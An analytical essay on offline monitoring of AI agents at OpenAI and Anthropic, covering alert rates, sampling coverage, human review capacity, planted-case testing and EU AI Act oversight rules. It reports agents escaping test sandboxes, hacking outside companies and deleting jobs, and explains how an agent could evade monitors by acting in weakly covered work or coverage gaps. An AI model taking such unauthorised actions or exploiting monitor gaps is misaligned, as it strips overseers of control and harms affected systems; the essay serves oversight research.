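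When staff find something serious, they discuss it on the company's internal chat and decide how much effort to put into it. They may undo the agent's action, search for similar ones, block that kind of action in future or change how they train the next model. They are less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear path to a major incident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the same sequence of monitoring, filtering and a small human audit at a typical AI lab.

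### OpenAI's first five months

No real session reached OpenAI's highest severity level, which is reserved for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately pursues hidden goals. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. Those 1,000 sessions amount to about 46 alerts a week and at most one session in 10,000.

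The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as other incidents. That is a good result, because without the monitor the company would have had to rely largely on those reports. But employees report only what they notice, so the result doesn't show what share of all incidents the monitor catches. As GovAI points out, if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour, we learn little from the monitor matching their reports.

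Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, obviously in 20 and subtly in 980, and employees report 15 of the obvious cases. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious cases and 30 subtle ones would flag 100% of what employees reported but only 5% of the misbehaviour. A monitor can also flag every reported case by chance when there are few reports. With ten reports, a monitor that catches three-quarters of such cases would have about a 6% chance of flagging all ten.

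For the same reason, the lack of alerts at the highest level could mean either that no agent was scheming or that the monitor can't detect scheming.

### How much the monitors cover

OpenAI said in March that its monitoring covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. That percentage leaves out other kinds of work. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors for agents' reasoning did not run on those tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

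Anthropic checks only a sample of some kinds of traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the blog ai.rud.is. One monitor reads everything that agents write when they reason at length in the most common agent tools. A second monitor, which also receives what the agent was responding to, checks 25% of consequential actions in common coding tools and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

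A 25% sample covers more than a quarter of agents' activity, because a session usually contains many actions and the second monitor also sees what came before each action it checks. If Anthropic samples each action independently, a session with ten consequential actions has a 94% chance of at least one check. At a 0.2% sampling rate, even a session with 100 actions has only an 18% chance. Overall, about half of the text from common agent tools reaches the second monitor at some point.

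Some sensitive work had no monitoring. In one case from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged that employee's AI use nor monitored it offline. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

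Tests of new models were another large gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In three incidents, models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic discovered this only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" in response to the company's argument that monitoring would reveal widespread misbehaviour.

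The question is fair, but these incidents happened where there was little monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how well a monitor judges the records it reads. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Records can be useful even if nobody checks them at the time. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet. A first scan looked for clues such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the three incidents again, along with a fourth from January that the company had discovered only in August, when it came across the transcripts while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

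### The people who read the flags

The table compares what the two companies have disclosed. The coverage figures measure different things, so they don't show which company monitors more.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tens of millions of sessions in five months | About 50 to 100 million records a week |
| Automated coverage | Over 99.9% of internal coding traffic | About half of the text from common agent tools (second monitor) |
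| Cases that people review | About 1,000 in five months | About 50 a week |
| Delay before human review | Three minutes after the flag in one incident | Almost always within a week |

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the second stage still discards 95%, 5,000 remain, and the AI-written summaries largely determine which 1% of those a person sees. The second stage can wrongly discard correct flags. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it prioritises more catastrophic kinds of behaviour.

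GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. The April assessment does include one small test of this, in which staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic and the second stage forwarded four. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

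Even less is known about how well reviewers judge what reaches them. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of either company's reviewers. The reviewers' accuracy could matter as much as the monitor's. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, the filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of those that reach them, people identify about 50% of the harmful sessions. Improving the monitor to 99% would raise that only to about 55%.

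Anthropic also uses monitors to check the tasks on which it trains its models, because flawed tasks can reward cheating. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. These reviewers were judging training tasks rather than agents' sessions, but they too had to decide whether an automated flag was correct. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them.

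GovAI recommends planting realistic attacks among the cases that reviewers read and publishing the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

### Delay and cost

Even when a monitor correctly flags a problem, the response can come too late. When an OpenAI agent contacted a chatbot outside the company, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. We can't tell from the timeline whether the reviewer was unsure what had happened, lacked the authority to stop the run or had trouble stopping it.

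Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge in flags. They calculate that people reviewing 50 cases a week would need years to work through 5,000 flags from a single incident. But Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times that many flags every week, and filters discard nearly all of them. A surge would overwhelm reviewers only if thousands of cases got through the filters and each needed separate attention. If one faulty agent had caused them all, stopping it might solve most of the problem.

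Routine review takes little human work. If each case took an hour, 50 cases would take one person little more than a working week. The cost of running the monitors is harder to estimate. Charnock and colleagues say that checking everything with the most capable models would be very expensive, so developers often use cheaper monitors widely and keep stronger ones for riskier work.

Investigating a serious incident costs much more. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They used AI to help review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, which cost roughly $400,000 in model use. Their visit was planned for two days but took six. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

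### What outside assessors have checked

Embedded assessors work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. The first such assessment of internal monitoring took place at Anthropic in early 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system. The employee found that the monitoring missed work done outside Claude Code and the actions of helper agents. Anthropic has fixed some of the problems the assessment uncovered.

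This was part of a wider study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google and Meta also took part, which is unusual because GovAI knows of no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that has published information about its own offline monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study's conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

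METR's published account of the Anthropic exercise doesn't mention any test of how people handled the flags. Charnock and colleagues recommend that future assessments cover how people handle flags and run continuously, because monitoring systems change often. Both companies' chief executives have since committed to hosting embedded assessors.

Even when outside reviewers get access, the public may not see the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Detection rates and review times would probably reveal less about how to build a better model, so companies have a weaker case for withholding them.

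### Has monitoring replaced human checks or led to more access?

Monitoring tens of millions of sessions didn't replace anyone whose job was to read them, but it could still have displaced other human checks. An employee who knows that every session is monitored may look less closely at what their own agent did. In April, Anthropic wrote that people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, and that staff usually checked Mythos Preview's work. The company has since limited human code review to its most critical code, but an AI code reviewer took over the rest, so offline monitoring may have had little effect on that decision.

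Agents' access has grown. In an April risk assessment, Anthropic said it often gave Mythos Preview more access than it gave earlier models, with less frequent human interaction. It attributed this to the model's reliability and alignment and did not credit the monitor. But it also relied on offline monitoring as a significant layer of defence in the same assessment, so monitoring was part of the case for accepting the risk of using the model, even if it wasn't the reason for granting the access.

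The best evidence that monitoring can make it acceptable to give agents more access comes from the weeks after the summer's incidents. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training, built monitors that look for attempts to escape, and then resumed most of the work. Some training tasks stayed on hold, awaiting either a person's review or a better monitor. If a monitor clears a task that would otherwise have waited for a person, it replaces a human check. The cybersecurity tests also resumed with stronger isolation, so monitoring wasn't the only condition for restarting them.

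Commercial pressure would have expanded agents' access even without monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives any company a strong reason to involve people less. The agent that deleted the computing jobs had access to very sensitive resources without any offline monitoring, so at least in that case, access didn't depend on such monitoring.

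A company could find out how much monitoring affects agents' permissions and human checking by comparing teams that came under monitoring at different times. If permissions grew and people spent less time checking agents' work soon after monitoring reached each team, monitoring probably contributed. Anthropic could make this comparison using its August expansion of monitoring. A company could also check whether managers cite monitoring when they approve new permissions, and whether they withdraw those permissions when the monitor stops working.

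Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish measures of how well they oversee their agents. These measures would be more informative alongside a record of what agents may do without human approval, which Chan and colleagues propose.

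## What wide coverage by weaker monitors does for control of AI agents

Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week and people read about 50 of them, so the company's control over its agents depends heavily on how its monitors choose those 50. A monitor that is fairly poor at judging individual actions can still be very useful for choosing which ones people read. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, 100 of them harmful, and its staff have time to read 10,000. The staff recognise 90% of the harmful actions they read.

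If staff pick actions at random, each month they read an average of one harmful action and catch 0.9. Suppose the company installs a monitor that reads everything, detects 60% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags about 1,060 actions, 60 of them harmful. Staff can read them all, catch 54 of the 60, and still have time to read another 8,940 actions. The monitor is worse than the staff at recognising harmful actions, but about one in 18 of the actions it flags is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 overall.

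Most of this gain disappears if the monitor raises too many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it flags about 50,000 actions. Staff can read only a fifth of them, so they catch about 11 harmful actions instead of 54, even though the monitor flags as many harmful actions as before. In this example, staff can no longer read every flag once the false alarm rate passes about 1%.

A company has some control over this rate. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz describes how OpenAI tuned its AI code reviewer. When told to report only serious bugs it was sure of, instead of every possible issue, the model raised far fewer false alarms but missed more real issues. Staff can catch more harmful actions with a stricter setting, even though the monitor misses more. If the setting cut the monitor's detection rate from 60% to 40% and its false alarm rate from 5% to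 0.1%, staff would catch 36 harmful actions instead of 11.

A second automated check on the flagged actions, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can improve the results further. The last row of the table assumes a check that keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

| What staff read | Actions read per month | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 10,000 | 0.9 |
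| Flags (60% detection, 0.1% false alarms) | 1,060 | 54 |
| Flags (60% detection, 5% false alarms) | 10,000 of about 50,000 | 11 |
| Flags (40% detection, 0.1% false alarms) | 1,040 | 36 |
| Flags (60% detection, 5% false alarms) after a second check | 2,550 | 49 |

The table optimistically assumes that a flag takes no longer to judge than any other action. Trębacz recalls thinking several times that the AI reviewer was wrong about a piece of code, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. If each flag took ten times as long as an ordinary action, staff could read only 1,000 flags a month. With the monitor in the second row, they could read nearly all the flags and would catch about 51 harmful actions. With the monitor in the third row, they would catch about one, no better than reading at random.

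Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much human reading an AI's own signals can save, using financial documents rather than agent actions. When the AI tools gave no confidence level, people had to check everything. When the tools had to cite a source and state their confidence in each answer, people could concentrate on the least confident 49% of answers. This kept the remaining errors below 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups, with the cut-off chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. But for summaries of real company filings, stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a monitor with similar scores would choose what people read more or less at random.

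### Estimating what the monitor missed

The company in the example knows about the 54 harmful actions its staff caught, but not the 40 that the monitor never flagged or the six that staff read and wrongly dismissed.

The obvious way to look for the 40 is to spend the 8,940 spare reviews on a random sample of unflagged actions. There are 998,940 of those, so the sample contains 0.36 harmful actions on average, and in 72% of months staff will find none. To see how little that tells them, we can ask how many harmful actions there would have to be for an empty sample to be a 5% fluke. For N unflagged actions and a sample of n, the answer is roughly

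3 × N / n = 3 × 998,940 / 8,940 ≈ 335.

This assumes that staff recognise every harmful action they read. They actually recognise 90%, which makes the figure about 370. So after nearly 9,000 reviews that found nothing, the company still can't rule out more than 300 missed harmful actions a month. The monitor's true detection rate could be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%.

The real uncertainty is probably greater, because people may also struggle to recognise the actions a monitor misses, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. If staff recognised only half of the missed actions they reviewed, finding none in the sample would be consistent with about 670 missed actions.

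Staff would have to read about 277,000 unflagged actions to find ten missed harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many the monitor misses each month. That would take 31 months of their spare time, and by then the company would be using different agents and probably a different monitor.

Staff could use the time to catch more harm instead of estimating it. If 20 of the 40 missed actions were among 20,000 that involved passwords or payments, staff who read 8,940 of those 20,000 would catch about eight. But the company would learn nothing about the other 980,000 or so actions.

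Harm that monitors miss sometimes comes to light in other ways, though often late. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) mention in *Suspicious Minds* that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and that independent researchers discovered this only months later.

### Planting harmful actions

A company can learn much more by planting harmful actions. Suppose it adds 200 staged records to the month's million records and the monitor flags 120 of them. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about seven points, and the only extra work for staff is reading 120 more flags. If staff can't tell which flags are staged, the test also measures how often they recognize a harmful action that the monitor has flagged.

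Planted cases measure detection only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful actions are of familiar kinds and the monitor catches 70% of them, while the other 20 are of kinds nobody has considered and it catches 20% of those. It catches 60 in total, but a test made up of familiar kinds would put its detection rate at 70%. That error isn't large, but the company wouldn't know that the monitor misses 16 of the 20 unfamiliar actions, which might include the most serious.

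The person planting the cases can also be wrong about which are harmful. In Ahuja's study, one test case described a client whose finances fell below every legal threshold for a category, but the answer key marked the client as qualifying. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. The error passed every layer of Ahuja's automatic checks and was noticed only because one result looked implausible.

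Planted cases give a decent estimate for known dangers, and random reading occasionally finds a danger that nobody knew to plant. A company with 8,940 spare reviews a month can do both.

### Mistakes and deliberate evasion

A monitor that misses 40% of harmful actions can still be good at finding the causes of mistakes, because mistakes tend to repeat. An agent that misunderstands how the company stores its backups may delete the wrong files every few days. Suppose ten such misunderstandings each cause ten of the 100 harmful actions. Each action has a 54% chance of being flagged and recognised, so if those chances are independent, staff have about a one in 2,400 chance of missing all ten actions from one cause. They would almost certainly find all ten causes in the first month and could then prevent mistakes that the monitor would have missed. Random reading would usually reveal one cause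 at most.

The calculation fails if the monitor misses the same kind of mistake every time. A monitor that always recognises six of the ten causes and never recognises the other four also has a 60% detection rate, but the company would never learn of those four from the monitor's flags. A company should therefore record which kinds of harm its monitor misses, as well as how many cases it misses.

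Deliberate evasion is a harder problem than mistakes because an agent that knows where the monitor is weak can act there. Suppose the monitor catches 65% of harmful actions in nine-tenths of the agents' work and 15% in the rest. It would catch 60 of 100 harmful actions if they were mistakes spread evenly across the work, but only 15 if an agent deliberately took all 100 in the weaker tenth.

Small gaps in coverage matter for the same reason. A monitor that covers 99.9% of a million actions leaves 1,000 unchecked. If harmful actions are accidents, only one falls into that gap every ten months or so, and the company can reasonably ignore the gap. But an agent that knew about the gap could take all its harmful actions there.

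Random human reading is more valuable against evasion than it looks, because an agent can't predict which actions people will read. Staff who read 8,940 unflagged actions have less than a 1% chance of catching any particular one. But if an agent took 100 harmful actions that all escaped the monitor, staff would have about a 55% chance of catching at least one, provided they still recognised 90% of the harmful actions they read. Catching one could be enough to start an investigation.

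The weight to give evasion depends on how likely agents are to attempt it. O'Keefe and Winter list several incidents from 2026 in which agents broke into real systems. Agents from Anthropic ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini escaped a testing environment and hacked several companies. These incidents are better evidence that agents will take unauthorised actions than that they will evade oversight. A multi-day break-in is clearly more than a slip like deleting the wrong file, but an agent may break into a system to complete its task without trying to hide from a monitor.

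*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives two reasons to take evasion seriously anyway. The text used to train language models contains many examples of people and organisations avoiding oversight. Later training may also reward a model for getting past the people or programs that grade its work. The paper concludes that telling an agent not to evade oversight isn't enough, and that companies need limits outside the model. For example, an agent's ability to fool the monitor matters less if the agent has no access to the payment system.

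The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A detection rate measured on one generation of agents may therefore not hold for the next, so a company should repeat its planted tests whenever it changes the agent or the monitor.

### When the monitor resembles the agent

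Companies often build their monitors from the same models as their agents. Trębacz says that OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are part of the same Codex model, and warns that the writer may avoid what the reviewer catches "by default". This could happen without any intent to evade, because models from one company learn from much of the same text and receive similar training, so they are likely to share some gaps in knowledge. If an agent uses an unsafe command because nothing in its training suggested the command was unsafe, a monitor built from the same model may well approve it.

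Agents correct many of their own errors as they work, so the errors that remain are disproportionately those the model failed to detect. A monitor based on the same model has to find these remaining errors, so its detection rate on faults written by people, or on planted commands, may overstate how many of the agent's own faults it would catch.

A second look by the same model can still help, because the monitor is searching for problems instead of finishing the work and may have information that the agent lacked. Ahuja's results are mildly discouraging. Having a model reread its answers against the source document took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and produced no detectable improvement in accuracy. Among the 15 comparisons that differed, accuracy rose in four and fell in 11, which could be chance. But the model was correcting its own answers on a small set of document tasks, so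 the result is weak evidence about a separate monitor that looks for dangerous commands.

Shared blind spots also reduce the value of adding more monitors. If the company in the example adds a second monitor with the same 60% detection rate and the two miss things independently, together they flag 84 of the 100 harmful actions. Suppose instead that no monitor built from that family of models can detect 30 of the 100, and that the two monitors' misses among the other 70 are independent. Each still catches 60, but together they catch only about 69. A second monitor built from another company's model might add more, even if it caught slightly fewer on its own.

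Comparing the two monitors won't necessarily reveal the problem. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch are marked. The same method can estimate the number of harmful actions from the overlap between what two monitors find. If one finds 50, the other finds 48 and they have 40 in common, the estimated total is 50 × 48 / 40 = 60. But we would expect the same numbers if there were 100 harmful actions and neither monitor could detect 40 of them. The company would conclude that the monitors had together found 58 of 60 harmful actions, when they had found 58 of 100.

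User feedback has a similar weakness. More than 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's AI reviewer were positive, according to a summary of Trębacz's talk, but those reactions don't cover problems the reviewer failed to flag.

### Better oversight or more autonomy?

Wide monitoring, even when imperfect, helps people respond to harmful actions they would otherwise never see. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. This argument is strong for a company whose agents already take a million actions a month. A mediocre monitor raises the number of harmful actions caught from about one to 54 by showing people which actions to check, rather than by replacing them.

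Naito objects that an AI checker has to be checked too, and that someone who approves work because an unverified checker passed it is certifying work nobody reviewed. Trębacz has already seen signs of this at OpenAI, where some people assume code is safe to release once the AI reviewer approves it. She adds that it isn't yet a prominent problem for developers to ignore the issues the reviewer finds. A false sense of safety can also lead a company to withdraw human reviewers where they are still worth having, which happens in the economic model when a firm overestimates its monitor.

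Naito's objection shows that the monitor's approval shouldn't count as a human's, and planted tests can partly verify that approval. The objection doesn't show that the company was safer without the monitor. The more important question is what the agents would have been allowed to do without it.

If the company would have run its million actions a month anyway, the monitor cuts the number of harmful actions that escape notice from about 99 a month to 46. But suppose the company had previously limited its agents to 10,000 actions a month so that staff could read every one. Those actions would have included one harmful action on average, and staff would have missed it one time in ten. If the company then allows a million because it has the monitor, the number of harmful actions that escape notice rises from one every ten months to 46 a month. In that case the monitor has not made the company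 safer, though the agents also do a hundred times as much work, which may be worth the added risk.

Most companies will be somewhere between these cases. If the monitor leads this company to expand from a million actions, the whole safety benefit is gone once its agents take about 2.2 million. Giving agents more access can have the same effect, even if they take no more actions. If harmful actions cause three times as much damage because agents can now change customers' data, the 46 that still get through do more harm than the 99 that did before.

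Growth also uses up the staff's spare capacity. With the good monitor, flags take up about a tenth of that capacity, but if the number of actions doubles every year, they will exceed it in a little over three years. Staff must then skip some flags or skim them all. Naito shows that hiring delays this only modestly when the workload grows at a compound rate. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito prefers to limit how much work enters review. This should be easier for a company than for the patent offices and courts Naito has in mind, because a company decides how many agents it runs.

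Wide monitoring is therefore most valuable when agents are already acting unobserved, most of the harm comes from repeated mistakes, and people have time to investigate flags and reverse the damage. The objections are stronger when a company gives agents new powers because the monitor is in place, especially powers to take irreversible actions, or when agents may be trying to avoid detection. In those cases, the company needs to know how the monitor performs where it is weakest, which an average detection rate of 60% doesn't measure.

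### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act limits how far some companies can rely on automated checking. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behavior, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

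These rules don't apply yet because a law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For certain uses of AI in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, it is now August 2, 2028. Even then, the rules won't cover many agents. An agent that ranks job applicants could well count as high-risk, but one that fixes bugs on a shopping site probably won't.

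An automated monitor can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires oversight by natural persons, but people can use one as part of their oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads the article as requiring human approval before an action only where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. For most high-risk uses, people could review actions afterwards or step in while the agent is working. Reviewing afterwards may not be enough for irreversible actions such as payments or changes to a live database. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that an overseer needn't take part in every decision but must be able to intervene, and that a person who rubber-stamps the system's decisions provides no meaningful oversight.

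On this reading, the company in the example could plausibly comply with the monitor that produces 1,060 flags, if its staff can stop the agents and the actions the monitor misses aren't too dangerous. Its case would be much weaker with 50,000 flags and time to read a fifth of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning by the legal scholar Fink that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. Staff who have to sign off 50,000 flags would be in that position.

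This flexibility has one clear exception. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, and a monitor can't take the place of either person. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

Agents also make some of the article's assumptions harder to meet. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the article assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. A million actions a month is one every 2.6 seconds, day and night. Nobody can follow that without automated help, so effective human oversight of busy agents may in practice require a monitor, even though a monitor alone can't provide that oversight.

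Proving that the oversight works is difficult. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that regulators are no better placed than a system's customers to verify that an overseer could really override it. Records of the monitor's flags and the staff's decisions would help, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such records are only evidence of oversight and don't fulfil the duty themselves. A log can show that staff closed 10,000 flags without showing that they would have recognised a harmful action among them, so results from planted cases would be more convincing.

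A draft European standard may eventually clarify what companies have to do. The contents list of its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes sections on alert-triggered intervention, retrospective review, overload and testing for automation bias. Public consultation on the draft closed in October 2026, according to DIN's schedule. Once a standard of this kind is officially published, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament keeps up to date, shows that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.
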